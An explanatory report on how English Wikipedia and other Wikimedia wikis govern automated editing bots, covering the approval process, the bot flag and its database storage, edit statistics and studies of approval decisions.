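# How Wikipedia governs automated edits: bot approval, bot flags, edit summaries and page histories

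## What are Wikipedia's bots, and what record does each edit leave?

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write and almost anyone can edit. It began in January 2001 and runs on MediaWiki, software for wikis, which are websites whose readers can change the pages. A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits the wiki without a person deciding each edit. The first bot appeared in 2002, and in 2025 bots made more than one in six edits to the English edition.

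The volunteers govern these programs in four main ways. A bot's operator, the person who runs it and answers for its edits, must request approval for each task before the bot starts it. The bot's account then receives a bot flag, a right that lets people filter its edits out of feeds of new changes. Each edit should include an edit summary, a short explanation of what it does. Every page also has a public page history, a list of all its saved versions, which editors can use to undo mistakes.

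### What the bots do

A bot is a program that runs outside MediaWiki, the wiki software. It logs in under its own user account and sends its changes through an interface that MediaWiki offers to programs. In *The Lives of Bots*, a study of how bots came to fit into Wikipedia's community, Geiger (2011) reported that bot operators grew frustrated when users mistook a bot's work for a feature of the site.

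Most of the bots' work is routine. InternetArchiveBot finds archived copies of cited web pages that have disappeared and links to them from the article. ClueBot NG reverts vandalism by making a new edit that undoes the malicious one. It detects malicious edits with an artificial neural network, a statistical model trained on past vandalism. Lowercase sigmabot III moves old threads from discussion pages to archives. Legobot maintains the lists of open "requests for comment", in which editors ask outsiders to comment on a question. All four are on Wikipedia's list of core bots, where volunteers record the bots whose loss would noticeably disrupt the encyclopedia.

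SineBot, also on that list, signs comments that editors leave unsigned. A Wikipedia discussion page is an ordinary wiki page. In the classic way of commenting, an editor opens it, types at the end and saves. If the editor forgets to add a signature, other readers see a remark with no name or time on it. The page history shows who wrote it, but finding the right entry for a remark in a long discussion is tedious. People used to look up and add the missing names and times by hand. Geiger describes an editor called ZeroOne who was doing this in October 2006.

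Other bots add identifiers such as ISBNs to citations or alert groups of editors to discussions in their field. A few have administrators' powers, including ST47ProxyBot, which blocked millions of open proxies (relay servers that hide a user's IP address) between 2021 and 2024, according to Wikipedia's statistics page.

Bots seldom do work that depends on context. Wikipedia's bot dictionary, *Bots/Dictionary*, gives a spelling example. "Dr. Suess" is probably a misspelling of Dr. Seuss, the children's author, but it may also be a correct reference to Dr. Hans Eduard Suess, so a program that changed every instance would put errors into good articles. For such jobs, editors can use semi-automated tools, which propose changes for a person to confirm one by one. AutoWikiBrowser is among the most popular. The edits usually appear under the person's own account, so a very busy editor with a good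 tool, whom Wikipedians call a "meatbot", can look much like a bot.

### One edit, from saving to display

Suppose InternetArchiveBot finds a dead link in an article and sends MediaWiki the changed text with a summary. MediaWiki keeps the old text and stores the changed text as a new revision, which is a saved version of the page with its author, time and summary. The page's database record then points to this revision, so readers who open the article see the changed text.

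In *A Wikipedia Literature Review*, Martin (2010) attributes the robustness of the whole system to the fact that every edit is stored, so no single edit can destroy what was there before. Storing every edit takes much more space than storing only the current text. According to Wikipedia's statistics page, the current text of all pages on English Wikipedia came to about 166 gigabytes in 2026, while the text of all their revisions came to about 28,600 gigabytes.

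The new revision also becomes the top line of the article's page history, which anyone can open from a tab marked "View history". That line holds most of what a reviewer has to go on:

- **Account.** By custom a bot has an account separate from its operator's, with "bot" somewhere in the name and a clear pointer to the person who runs it.
- **Time.** MediaWiki stamps each revision with the date and time in UTC, the world standard time.
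- **Size.** A figure in bytes shows how much longer or shorter the page has become. An archived link adds some text, so the figure is positive.
- **Summary.** The bot supplies this text itself, following whatever wording its operator programmed.
- **Change tags.** The software or an editing tool attaches these labels, for instance to name the tool that made the edit.

Each item in an edit's record has its limits. The change in size doesn't show whether an edit is correct, since replacing "Suess" with "Seuss" alters the size by zero bytes whether it is right or wrong. The account name identifies who is answerable for an edit, but not necessarily who composed it. In November 2006, for example, an administrator called Tawker entered his anti-vandalism program, AntiVandalBot, as a candidate for Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, the panel that settles its hardest disputes. Statements in the bot's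 name argued for its right to stand. Tawker denied that he was acting through the bot, though Geiger, who recounts the episode, treats the denial as a joke.

Research on tags is newer. In *An analysis of Wikipedia's special tags and their implications*, Ahamed, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined database queries with manual reading of revision histories to see how far tags can show where an edit falls between human and bot. That range runs from spell checking to AI-generated text that a person edits afterwards.

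A reviewer can check what a bot edit changed, without relying on the edit summary, by comparing two saved revisions of the page. MediaWiki computes the differences from the saved text and displays them. According to Wikipedia's help page on page histories, *Help:Page history*, this works for any two versions of a page, so an editor can compare a bot edit with the text just before it or see a year of changes in one view.

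MediaWiki also lists the edit in two feeds, so people can come across it without opening the article's history. Recent changes is the public feed of the latest edits across the whole wiki. Each line gives the page title, a link to the comparison, the account, the change in size and the summary. A watchlist is an editor's personal feed of edits to the pages they have chosen to follow. Martin counts watchlists among the tools Wikipedians use to combat vandalism effectively, since they show changes to the people who care about a page.

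An account with the bot flag can mark an individual edit as a bot edit, and recent changes then hides that edit unless the viewer asks to see it. Watchlists also have a setting to hide marked edits. (Wikipedians use "bot flag" for both the account right and the mark on an edit, which causes some confusion.) Bots may leave some edits unmarked, for example when they notify users of ongoing discussions. The page history lists bot edits whether or not they are marked.

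### The people around a bot

Operators are volunteers, and they may not have written the programs they run. Some host their bots on Toolforge, a set of servers that the Wikimedia Foundation provides, and others use their own machines. The list of core bots exists because volunteers worry about what happens when an operator leaves. A bot can evidently keep working long after the person responsible for it has stopped paying attention. According to the April 2025 version of the list, SineBot's operator was not very active and the bot's code was not available to others. Legobot was on its third operator, and nobody had actively maintained its code for years. The operator of Yapperbot, which invites editors to discussions, had been missing since 2020.

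Ordinary editors write the articles, read the feeds and complain to operators when a bot goes wrong. *Wikipedia at 25*, a Pew Research Center overview (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), reports more than 600,000 active users across all languages, counting people with an account and at least one edit in the previous 30 days. Of these, 45% contribute to English Wikipedia.

Administrators are editors who can also delete pages, protect them from editing and block accounts, including bot accounts. The database records each block with the administrator's name, the time, a reason and an expiry date. English Wikipedia had 810 administrators in the spring of 2026. A smaller group, the bureaucrats, can make other users administrators, and only they can give an account the bot flag on English Wikipedia. They usually defer on bots to the Bot Approvals Group, the volunteers who approve or refuse bot tasks.

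The Wikimedia Foundation, a donation-funded nonprofit, runs the servers for Wikipedia and its sister projects, but volunteers in each language edition set the rules on bots. Wikipedia had articles in 342 languages in late 2025, according to Seets and colleagues. The bot policies of other editions may differ considerably from the English one.

Wikipedia's language editions can differ greatly in how they treat articles created by bots. English Wikipedia restricts large-scale automatic article creation, after early bots uploaded many articles in a short time and caused technical problems. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, allowed it. Bots wrote most of its 6.1 million articles, chiefly Lsjbot, a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson. It is now the second-largest Wikipedia by number of articles, but has relatively few active users to maintain them. This report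 mainly uses English Wikipedia, the largest edition at about 7.2 million articles, to explain the rules on approval, flags and summaries.

### How many bots, and how many edits

According to Wikipedia's information page on bots, English Wikipedia had 292 accounts with the bot flag in March 2025 and more than 400 former bots. It had 2,742 approved bot tasks, some of which involve no editing. Bots are a tiny share of the about 53 million registered accounts, but they account for a large part of the activity. The counts below come from Wikipedia's statistics page for 2025 and from an earlier version of that page for 2024. The percentages are calculated from rounded figures.

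| | Edits in 2024 | By bots | Bot share | Edits in 2025 | By bots | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 72 million | 24 million | 33% | 62 million | 11 million | 18% |
| All Wikipedias | 180 million | 71 million | 39% | 172 million | 47 million | 27% |
| All Wikimedia projects | 597 million | 310 million | 52% | 517 million | 201 million | 39% |

The bottom row includes sister projects such as Wikidata, a shared database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a store of images and other media. Seets and colleagues report a bot share of nearly 40% for 2024. Most of their findings concern English Wikipedia, but this figure matches the row for all Wikipedias. The share on English Wikipedia that year was a third.

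Bots' edits to English Wikipedia fell by more than half in a single year, while human edits rose slightly, from 48 to 51 million. A few very large jobs may explain such swings. In June 2024, MalnadachBot topped Wikipedia's list of bots by number of edits, with 11.6 million over its lifetime, more than all the bots on English Wikipedia together made in 2025. ClueBot NG, whose work is ongoing, had made 6.4 million edits and InternetArchiveBot 5.2 million. Because one account can make so many edits, the start or end of a single clean-up can shift bots' share of the year's edits by many percentage points.

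The share of edits is also a rough measure of what bots contribute. AnomieBOT, which had made 6.3 million edits by the same date, is best known for adding dates to the maintenance notices at the top of articles. Each of those additions counts as one edit, as does a new article or a careful rewrite.

Researchers who counted in 2005 and 2006 found that bots made at most 2 to 4% of edits, and many later studies excluded bots for that reason. Geiger objected to this in 2011, when bots made about 16% of edits to English Wikipedia and were 17 of its 20 most active accounts. In other large editions, the share then ranged from about 10% in Japanese to 30% in French. The English share for 2025 is close to Geiger's figure, but it was one third only a year earlier, so the similarity doesn't mean that little has changed since 2011.

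## How does a bot get permission to edit, and lose it?

English Wikipedia had bots before it had rules for them. In October 2002 a program called rambot began creating articles about towns and cities in the United States by filling a simple template with census figures. Its operator was Derek Ramsey, a software developer who edits as Ram-Man. He says in *User:Ram-Man* that he joined Wikipedia in September 2002, about a month earlier. Rambot created about 30,000 articles between 18 and 26 October, according to Wikipedia's page on the history of its bots.

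The whole English edition had only 50,000 articles at the time, by the count in reframetech's *My Colleague the Robot* (2017), an article on how Wikipedians and bots work together. An editor who joined soon afterwards told NHPR, New Hampshire's public radio, that the import enlarged Wikipedia by about 40% in a week and alarmed a lot of people. (30,000 articles on top of 50,000 would be 60%, so one of these figures is off.)

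An error in the census data corrupted about 2,000 of the new articles, which made extra work for human editors. The import also flooded recent changes, which made it hard to see what else was happening on the site. According to reframetech, the community wanted to stop using bots completely, at least for a while, but then decided to allow those that met strict requirements. Ramsey's program also had defenders. Wikipedia's *Bots/Archive 1*, which preserves the early debate on bot rules, includes a list of the benefits of bots, which describes the small-town bot as well designed and notes that people had already expanded the entry on Newton, Massachusetts.

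Wikipedia's first bot policy came out of that debate. The Bot Approvals Group has existed in some form since 2004, according to *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017), a study of bots that undo each other's edits. Ramsey later joined the group and, according to Geiger, approved another editor's bot in December 2006, the same day its operator applied.

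### From request to flag

Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, sets strict rules for reasons that fit rambot well. A bot can edit far faster than a person, people look less closely at each of its edits, and it can cause severe disruption if it malfunctions.

An operator first registers a separate account for the bot, with a user page that names the operator. The operator must repair any damage the bot does and make sure that questions about its edits get prompt, civil answers. Operators may test a program without permission if they make very few edits and keep to test pages. They may also run it on pages in their own user area.

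Almost everything else needs a request for approval, the public application in which an operator describes one task. Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/PearBOT 7* (2020) is a typical example. An editor, Trialpears, wanted to remove links to sister-project pages that did not exist. Trialpears stated that the bot would be automatic (the other choices are supervised and manual), was written in Python and would run only once. The source code was to follow the next day. The form also has fields for the estimated number of pages and for links to earlier discussions, where Trialpears linked to a thread on the same job. Trialpears later withdrew the request.

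The operator links to earlier discussions because they have to show that other editors want the task. According to the policy, agreement among a few people on a page that hardly anyone reads has frequently led to controversy once the wider community noticed. The group therefore often asks operators to post a notice where the affected editors will see it. Members of the group and other editors can then ask questions or object on the request page.

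Next, a member of the group usually authorises a trial, a limited run that people check before full approval. The group sets the trial's length, such as the limit of 200 edits or four days in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Hazard-Bot 18* (2013). The operator reviews the trial edits and corrects mistakes, and the group can extend the trial if problems appear. The group can also skip the trial. It may give speedy approval to simple, uncontroversial tasks from trusted operators, and a speedy refusal to new editors who propose something it commonly refuses.

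If the group approves the task, a bureaucrat gives the account the bot flag and the operator can start the full run. Wikipedia archives every closed request, so anyone who later doubts whether a bot is doing its proper job can look up what its operator proposed.

The process is stricter for bots with administrators' powers. Their operators must already be administrators, and the community has to discuss the task in a suitable forum before the group considers it. Operators must also show the code to any administrator or member of the group who asks. Operators of ordinary bots can keep their code private, as SineBot's operator did.

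### What a task has to satisfy

The policy requires the operator to show that the bot is harmless and useful, doesn't use resources unnecessarily, performs only tasks that have consensus, follows the other policies and guidelines, and writes informative edit summaries and messages.

"Harmless" is vague, but rules on particular tasks make it more specific. Bots should not assign people to categories or make unsupervised changes that depend on context, such as spelling corrections. An operator can get an exception by showing that the bot will make no false positives, meaning changes to text that was already correct. The community can also agree to tolerate a certain rate of false positives, as it does for bots that revert vandalism.

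Cosmetic changes, which alter a page's code without changing what readers see, usually need an agreed exception as well. They are mostly harmless, but they fill page histories and watchlists with edits that aren't worth reviewing. Large-scale creation of articles always needs approval, even if a person assists the program. Editors never set a threshold, though nobody opposed the suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50". At its average pace, rambot would have created more than 50 articles in half an hour.

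By custom, a bot also makes no more than twenty edits a minute unless the group has explicitly approved a higher rate. Bots without a flag should go slower, because their edits show up in people's watchlists, and so should bots whose work isn't urgent. Except on the most urgent tasks, bots should also edit slowly enough for people to review their edits. Taken literally, that is a much stricter limit, since twenty edits a minute comes to 28,800 a day.

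In a comment quoted in the policy, an editor called Headbomb compares approval to a driving licence. People who drive without a licence get into trouble even if they drive well, and those who have one still may not run anybody over. Approval is narrower than a driving licence, though, because it covers a single task rather than any journey.

Each approval covers a specific task, so bots' requests carry numbers. PearBOT 7, for example, was a request for PearBOT's seventh task. Operators can fix bugs and make small adjustments without asking again. If a bot archives old discussions for one group of editors, its operator can change the age at which it archives them. To start archiving another group's page, the operator should probably file a new request, although the Bot Approvals Group might approve it quickly. A bot with approval to remove deleted categories from articles would need further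 approval to remove deleted files. Some operators register a separate account for each task.

People who edit by hand with fast, semi-automated tools may also need approval. If it is unclear whether their editing amounts to running a bot, the Bot Approvals Group decides.

### How permission ends

Any editor can ask for a bot's approval to be re-examined on the bots' noticeboard, a public discussion page. Operators can also appeal a refusal there. The discussion can end with approval granted or revoked, the flag added or removed, or new conditions on the bot. A bot that works properly can still lose its approval if editors no longer want the task done. Geiger and Halfaker add that the group can revoke approval when an operator fails to respond to people's concerns. In an emergency, any administrator can block the bot before its approval is re-examined.

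The group has no authority over the operators themselves. Complaints about a person's conduct go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute resolution, and the most controversial cases may reach the Arbitration Committee.

If neither a bot nor its operator has made an edit or any other logged action for two years, the bot's approvals expire and it loses its flag, after a week's notice. An operator who comes back has to file a new request.

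This rule applies only when both the bot and its operator have been inactive. It removes old accounts that someone might otherwise revive or misuse, but it doesn't catch a running bot whose operator has disappeared. Yapperbot, whose operator is missing, would keep its approval under this rule as long as it kept editing. Somebody would have to notice that questions were going unanswered and ask for a re-examination.

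### Approval on smaller wikis

Dozens of language editions have their own bot policies or approval groups, generally modelled on the English ones. Wikis too small for that can rely on a global approval, which Geiger and Halfaker describe as much stricter. Its rules appear in Meta-Wiki's *Botirányelv*, a partly Hungarian version of the bot policy that applies across Wikimedia's projects. (Meta-Wiki is the site where volunteers from the different projects coordinate their work.)

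To get approval for a global bot, the operator opens a two-week discussion, of which interested wikis and editors are notified, and must show that several projects welcome the task, for instance by already having a flag for it on five or more wikis. The bot may then edit every wiki that accepts global bots. New wikis have accepted them by default since November 2022, but any community can opt out. English Wikipedia allows them but sets its own requirements.

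A global bot loses its status after a year without edits on the wikis that accept such bots, even if its operator is still active. It can also lose that status for repeatedly working outside its global role.

Some wikis offer a shortcut to approval for bots that only repair double redirects. A redirect is a page that sends readers to another page, and a double redirect sends them to a second redirect instead of an article. The operator first runs the bot without a flag for a week or 100 edits as a demonstration. A steward, a volunteer with powers across all the wikis, can then grant the flag without a local discussion.

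### Addbot's 32nd task

A large clean-up in 2013 shows how approval can work across many wikis at once. Wikipedia articles used to contain hidden links to the same article in other languages, which dozens of bots had added and updated for years. When Wikidata began to store the links centrally, the copies in the articles became redundant.

On 14 February 2013, Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia Deutschland, requested permission on English Wikipedia for his bot, Addbot, to remove language links from articles. This was Addbot's 32nd task. For each article, the bot would check whether Wikidata had an entry, read the language links listed there, and delete those links from the article's text. Several members of the Bot Approvals Group discussed the plan and approved a full run within two days.

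Shoreland also obtained approval from many other language editions and a global approval for the small ones. He set up a central page listing which wikis had agreed and when the bot would run on each. In 146,614 cases between 5 and 25 March, Addbot removed links that other bots had added to English Wikipedia. That averages about five cases a minute.

Geiger and Halfaker report that the job went as planned, with no major objections. Someone who looked only at the database might mistake it for an extraordinary attack by one bot on the work of many others. Their paper opens by describing it that way, as a parody, before explaining what Shoreland had arranged.

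A passage in Wikipedia's *Wikidata interwiki RFC*, a page about the move to central links, warned, however, that edits that only removed the old links would add more than 4 million entries to the database "for no good reason". It said editors should remove the links only while changing something else. People make much the same complaint about cosmetic edits, and it concerns the burden of the edits more than any harm to the articles.

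HagermanBot, which added missing signatures to comments, was also approved within two days, in December 2006. According to Geiger, one member of the group asked for a proof of concept, asked a technical question and approved the bot, and no other editors took part. Many people then objected when the bot began to sign their comments. The time each request took does little to explain why one went smoothly and the other did not. I think whom the operator had asked beforehand matters more, though two cases can't settle it.

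### What goes with approval

For *Factors Influencing Approval of Wikipedia Bots*, Dalgali and Crowston (2020) collected the project pages of 100 bots in spring 2019, including the discussion and outcome of each request for approval. They compared the most common words and two-word phrases in successful and unsuccessful requests, and used a statistical model to group the discussions by topic. They also tested whether approval was related to features such as the number of pages the bot would edit.

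Phrases such as "edits made" and "looks good" were common in the discussions of approved bots, and "can't cope" was common in those of refused ones. Dalgali and Crowston conclude that usefulness is associated with approval. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because people write "edits made" when they report on a trial, and a request that the group refuses early never reaches a trial. Some of these phrases may therefore reflect how far a request progressed more than why it succeeded.

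Approval was more clearly connected with whether the bot ran automatically. Manual bots' odds of approval were less than a tenth of the comparison group's. Automation was the only significant predictor when Dalgali and Crowston tested the bots' features and the length of discussion together. The number of pages and the number of runs per month made no significant difference. Approved requests were under discussion for longer, about 21 days on average compared with 12 for refused ones, but this difference was only just statistically significant when they tested it alone.

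The kind of task didn't predict the outcome either. One operator made two requests to fix formatting errors with the editing tool AutoWikiBrowser. The group approved the one for misplaced ordinal numbers but refused the one for unmatched square brackets because too many of the brackets depended on context. It refused another of the operator's requests because experienced bots were already doing the job. A different applicant described a bot's function only as making tedious repetitive edits, which a member of the group called far too vague.

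Dalgali and Crowston were surprised to find no sign of harm among the most common words, even though the policy first requires bots to be harmless. They recommend that operators list possible harms and remedies in their requests. That seems sensible, and HagermanBot's request, for example, had no such list. But a count of common words can miss a discussion of harm. The refusal over square brackets was about the danger of damaging good text, which people could discuss without using the word "harm".

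In a later and larger study, *To Automate or Not*, Zheng, Chen and Mai (2024) used large language models to extract themes from 2,155 request pages. Technological factors influenced decisions most, followed by users' interaction with the bot and then platform governance standards. Both studies suggest that the discussions focus mainly on whether the bot works, so it matters how much a trial can establish.

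### What an error-free trial proves

One of the approved bots in the 2020 study, DannyS712 bot, made 52 trial edits for its 33rd task, and its operator saw no errors. A simple calculation roughly illustrates how much evidence such a result gives that a bot is reliable.

Suppose a bot gets a proportion *p* of its edits wrong, and a reviewer checks *n* edits chosen at random. If errors are independent, the chance that all *n* edits are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 50 edits without an error, the bound is about 5.8%, so the trial is compatible with a bot that gets more than one edit in twenty wrong.

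| Edits checked, none wrong | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that a bot with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 61% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |

A bot with a 1% error rate would probably pass a trial of 50 edits, and would then make about 1,000 bad edits in a run of 100,000. This is a worst case, and most bots that pass may make far fewer errors.

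A bot's errors are seldom independent, because the same program handles every page and a bug that affects one page tends to affect all similar pages. This can make a trial more informative than the calculation suggests, since a bug that spoils every edit will show up in the first few. But if a bug affects only an unusual type of page, it won't appear in a trial without such pages, however many edits the reviewer checks. Suppose 50 trial edits cover only five page layouts, and the bot handles each layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The reviewer then has five independent observations instead of 50. Even if the layouts were a random selection and the reviewer found no errors, the upper bound on the proportion of faulty layouts would be about 45%.

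Rambot's errors had a common cause of this sort. About 2,000 of its 30,000 articles (roughly 7%) were defective, so a random sample of 50 would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of them. But if the faulty entries were grouped together in the census data and the trial took the first 50 towns, all 50 articles could have been fine.

Trials can miss problems for other reasons too. The operator is responsible for reviewing the edits, and may overlook the same unusual case they forgot when writing the program. A website or template that the bot relies on may change after the trial. For a single run over a known set of pages, the operator can avoid much of this uncertainty by listing every change in advance and having people check the whole list. The bot policy mentions such a list as one way to show that a context-sensitive task will produce no false positives.

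## What does the bot flag do?

The bot flag puts an account in the "bot" user group, which has a set of rights in MediaWiki. Only one of these rights concerns the bot mark, which hides a single edit from the default view of recent changes. The flag stays with the account until someone removes it, but the account can save each edit with or without the mark.

### How an edit gets its mark

A bot that edits through MediaWiki's programming interface can send a "bot" parameter with each edit. MediaWiki marks the edit as a bot edit only if the program sets this parameter and the account has the right to use it, according to *Flow should support making actions as a bot and set rc_bot accordingly*, an entry on Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track bugs and requests. If the account lacks that right, MediaWiki ignores the parameter.

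Edits made through the ordinary web form have the opposite default. MediaWiki's *Manual:recentchanges table*, which documents the database table behind the feed, says that a flagged account's edit gets the mark unless the submitted form contains "bot=0". An operator who logs in as the bot to fix something by hand therefore produces hidden edits, even though a program's edits are visible if its programmer forgets to set the bot parameter.

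The "Hide bots" filter hides edits that are marked as bot edits, though people sometimes expect it to work by account. In July 2022, a user complained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Changes by bot account are listed, though "Hide bots" filter is activated* that a bot's edits still appeared with the filter on. A developer checked Persian Wikipedia's database and found that the edits had no mark. Operators can't easily add a missing mark afterwards. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Allow sysops and/or bot operators to retroactively mark bot edits as bot* is an open request for a way to do so.

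Other operators leave the mark off on purpose. When developers were working on Automoderator, a Wikimedia tool that automatically reverts probable vandalism, none of the active anti-vandalism bots used the mark, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. The developers had Automoderator leave it off by default too, but proposed letting each wiki choose. A revert removes somebody's work, so there is good reason to let other people see it.

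In 2015, a Swedish Wikipedia editor removed the bot flag three times in a week from the account that delivers mass messages, so that its activity would show in recent changes. This made no difference, because the software treated the account as a bot even without the flag. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Configurable bot flag for MediaWiki message delivery account* describes the problem, which developers have since resolved.

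Developers also have to stop people without the flag from marking their edits as bot edits. In 2022 they found that a new programming interface for Wikibase, the software behind Wikidata, let anyone do this, even without logging in, because the code passed on the `bot` parameter without checking the account's rights. A vandal could have used the bug to hide edits from the default feed. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Wikibase REST API ignores `bot` user right* started as a restricted security report, although the interface was not yet in public use and the risk was rated low.

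According to Wikimedia Phabricator, a program can't mark deletions, blocks and other logged actions individually as bot actions, unlike edits, and recent changes filters them by whether the account is in the bot group. Automated deletions from an administrator's own account therefore stay in the feed. This may have changed in part, since MediaWiki's documentation of the current code includes an optional "forceBotFlag" setting for new log entries.

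### The other rights in the bot group

MediaWiki's *Manual:User rights* listed eight default rights for the bot group in 2022. *User group rights*, a page on a wiki run by the biodiversity data network GBIF, lists the same eight. Each wiki can change the defaults.

| Right | What it allows | Who else has it by default |
|---|---|---|
| bot | Marking edits as bot edits | Nobody |
| nominornewtalk | Making minor edits to discussion pages without setting off "new messages" alerts | Nobody |
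| autopatrol | Having one's own edits count as already checked | Administrators |
| apihighlimits | Fetching more data in one request | Administrators |
| suppressredirect | Renaming a page without leaving a redirect | Administrators |
| editsemiprotected | Editing pages closed to new and unregistered users | Administrators and established accounts |
| autoconfirmed | Avoiding speed limits tied to an IP address | Administrators and established accounts |
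| writeapi | Editing through the programming interface | Everyone |

The last row means that a program can edit without a flag. By default, MediaWiki accepts edits through its programming interface from anyone who can edit, so people must notice and block bots that run without approval.

The higher limits mainly help bots that read a lot of data. According to MediaWiki's built-in help, an ordinary account can fetch up to 500 recent changes in one request, and a bot can fetch up to 5,000. A bot reading 100,000 entries needs 20 requests instead of 200.

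The right to skip message alerts deals with a narrower problem, false alerts about new messages. Delaney, an editor, had an idea for a bot that would replace common templates with the text they produce. Most of the templates were on discussion pages, so the bot's edits would have sent false alerts to many users. Turning off alerts for all bot edits to these pages would not have worked, because some bots leave real messages there. Under the present rule, a bot's edit sets off no alert if it is marked as minor, so bots can mark routine cleanup as minor and leave real messages unmarked.

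"Patrolling" is an optional feature that lets users record that they have checked a change. The database marks each change as unchecked, checked by a person or passed automatically by the software. Bot edits go into the last group because, according to Feed The Beast Wiki's page on bots, bots make so many of them. An automatic pass is therefore not evidence that an edit is right.

Other tools also use the bot flag. CVNBot, which reports changes to volunteers who look for vandalism, hides flagged actions by default, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Watchlist e-mails are an exception. *Add user preference to opt out of email notification for bot edits*, a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, says these e-mails can flood users when a bot is active on the pages they follow, but developers declined the request.

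If a watchlist shows only the latest change to each page, hiding that change can also hide an earlier edit by a person. Wikipedia advises editors who hide edits with a script to set the watchlist to show all changes.

### Temporary flags and mass reverts

People can flood a feed too. On Bosnian Wikipedia, somebody apparently running a script deleted pages for hours. The deletions filled a chat channel that volunteers used to monitor several small wikis, and one volunteer complained that the channel was of little use for anything else in the meantime.

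Some wikis let people avoid this with a temporary "flood flag". gopher65 requested one for Wikimedia's Strategic Planning wiki and included the necessary settings, which create a group called "flood" whose only right is "bot". Administrators can add themselves to the group before a repetitive job and remove themselves afterwards, and bureaucrats can remove anyone who stays in it. The software doesn't require a request for approval or a trial, so administrators are trusted to use the flag only when they need it.

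According to Wikipedia's bot dictionary, English Wikipedia doesn't offer such a flag to "meatbots", the people who make large numbers of repetitive edits. They can instead register a "manual bot", a separate account from which a person makes the edits, but it needs approval like any other bot.

Administrators can also use the bot mark when they clean up after a vandal. The rollback button undoes all of one user's latest edits to a page. If an administrator adds "bot=1" to the rollback link, MediaWiki marks both the revert and the edits it undoes as bot edits. If a vandal has damaged 300 pages with one edit each, reverting them this way removes 600 entries from the default feed, 300 by the vandal and 300 by the administrator. The legend in MediaWiki's help for recent changes therefore defines a bold "b" as the mark of an edit made by a bot or hidden by an administrator.

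### Where MediaWiki stores the mark

MediaWiki stores the mark in a database field called rc_bot, which is 1 for marked edits and 0 for all others. The field belongs to the recentchanges table, which MediaWiki uses to build recent changes, watchlists and the list of new pages. Page histories come from the revision table. The manual lists a counterpart there for the recentchanges field that marks minor edits, but none for rc_bot.

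In Wikimedia Phabricator's *filter history of edits on bots (hidebots=1)*, a user asks for a way to hide bot edits in page histories, because on some pages they greatly outnumber human edits. The reply is "No bot flag in the revision table." The request is still open, with low priority.

MediaWiki periodically deletes old rows from the recentchanges table, and an edit's bot mark is lost with its row. The page history still shows the edit's author, time and summary. The default age limit for rows is 90 days, according to MediaWiki's *Manual:$wgRCMaxAge*, but a developer writes on Wikimedia Phabricator that all Wikimedia sites use 30 days. Some rows may survive longer if the clean-up doesn't run regularly.

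Rebuilding the recentchanges table doesn't reliably restore the bot marks. A script can refill the table from the page and revision tables, but those never contained the marks, so it has to derive them from other data. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Recent changes wrongly show as "b" for bot after update* describes a wiki where the script marked every earlier edit as a bot's, which hid those edits by default. The person running the wiki could correct the list only by changing the values in the database.

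Storing the bot mark permanently would require a new field in the revision table, as a commenter on Wikimedia Phabricator pointed out. In another discussion there, one participant wanted to store both the bot mark and the patrol mark in that table. Another, Matthew Britton, replied that the bot mark made some sense where it was, since it was originally meant to keep bulk edits out of recent changes. A month of storage is plenty for that purpose, but much too short for someone who wants to know, years later, which parts of an article came from programs.

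### Recognising a bot edit later

The account name is usually the best clue that a bot made an edit, but it is missing if the bot has accidentally logged out. Wikipedia's bot policy therefore requires new bots, and bots that have made this mistake before, to use a check that stops them from editing while logged out.

A program can also edit through a person's account. OAbot, for example, makes edits through the accounts of users who give it permission, so the page history shows the user's name. This is the policy's preferred method when an editor directs a bot to make a particular change. If the bot uses its own account, it must disclose who directed the edit, usually with a link in the edit summary.

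Checking which accounts are in the bot group seems more reliable than going by names, but it shows only which accounts have the flag now. It would miss edits by former bots that have lost the flag, and it would count edits that an account made before receiving it. When someone suggested this method in the discussion about filtering page histories, another participant objected that it would be retroactive.

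MediaWiki logs changes to user rights, so a reader can work out whether an account had the bot flag on a given day. The log doesn't show whether a particular edit was marked as a bot edit. If a person briefly had a flood flag, for example, it shows only that their edits in that period could have been marked. Edit summaries and change tags may fill some of these gaps if the operator or the editing tool supplied them.

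### Identifying bots and hiding their edits

The bot mark on an edit is a better guide to whether someone wanted the edit hidden than to whether a program made it. A comment in *RecentChange.php*, part of MediaWiki's source code, explains the mark, rc_bot, as "is bot, hidden", but the two often don't coincide. Anti-vandalism bots leave the mark off so that their edits stay visible, which means the feed doesn't label those edits as automated. Edits by people with a flood flag, and by vandals whose edits an administrator has rolled back with the mark, appear as bot edits because someone wanted them hidden.

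Hiding bot edits helps reviewers most on wikis where the majority of edits come from bots. Bots make about 90% of changes on Wikidata, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add bot flag to change propagation parameter*. Wikipedia editors can include Wikidata changes in their feeds, but these changes originally arrived without the bot flag, so editors couldn't filter out the bots until developers fixed this.

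Filtering out bot edits would have shortened English Wikipedia's feed by less than a fifth on average in 2025. But bots often work in bursts. At the usual maximum speed, a single bot adds 1,200 lines an hour to the feed, which makes human edits easy to miss.

Another argument, from XMS Wiki's page on bots, is that bot edits need less scrutiny than human ones because bots are approved for well-defined tasks and people will quickly block them if they do anything else. The point about approval is reasonable, at least for simple tasks, but the point about blocking is less convincing. Someone has to notice that a bot has gone wrong before anyone can block it, and hiding its edits makes that less likely.

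By default, the lists of recent changes hide edits marked as bot edits, though viewers can change the filter and bots with the flag can leave edits unmarked. Geiger objects that once an account has the flag, its edits disappear from these lists, so editors don't review them. This is a little too strong, but most people probably keep the default settings.

A new bot has no flag during its first trial, so its edits, perhaps 50 of them, appear in the default feed for everyone to see. Its edits can disappear from that feed just as the full run begins, so fewer people are likely to notice any errors that the trial missed.

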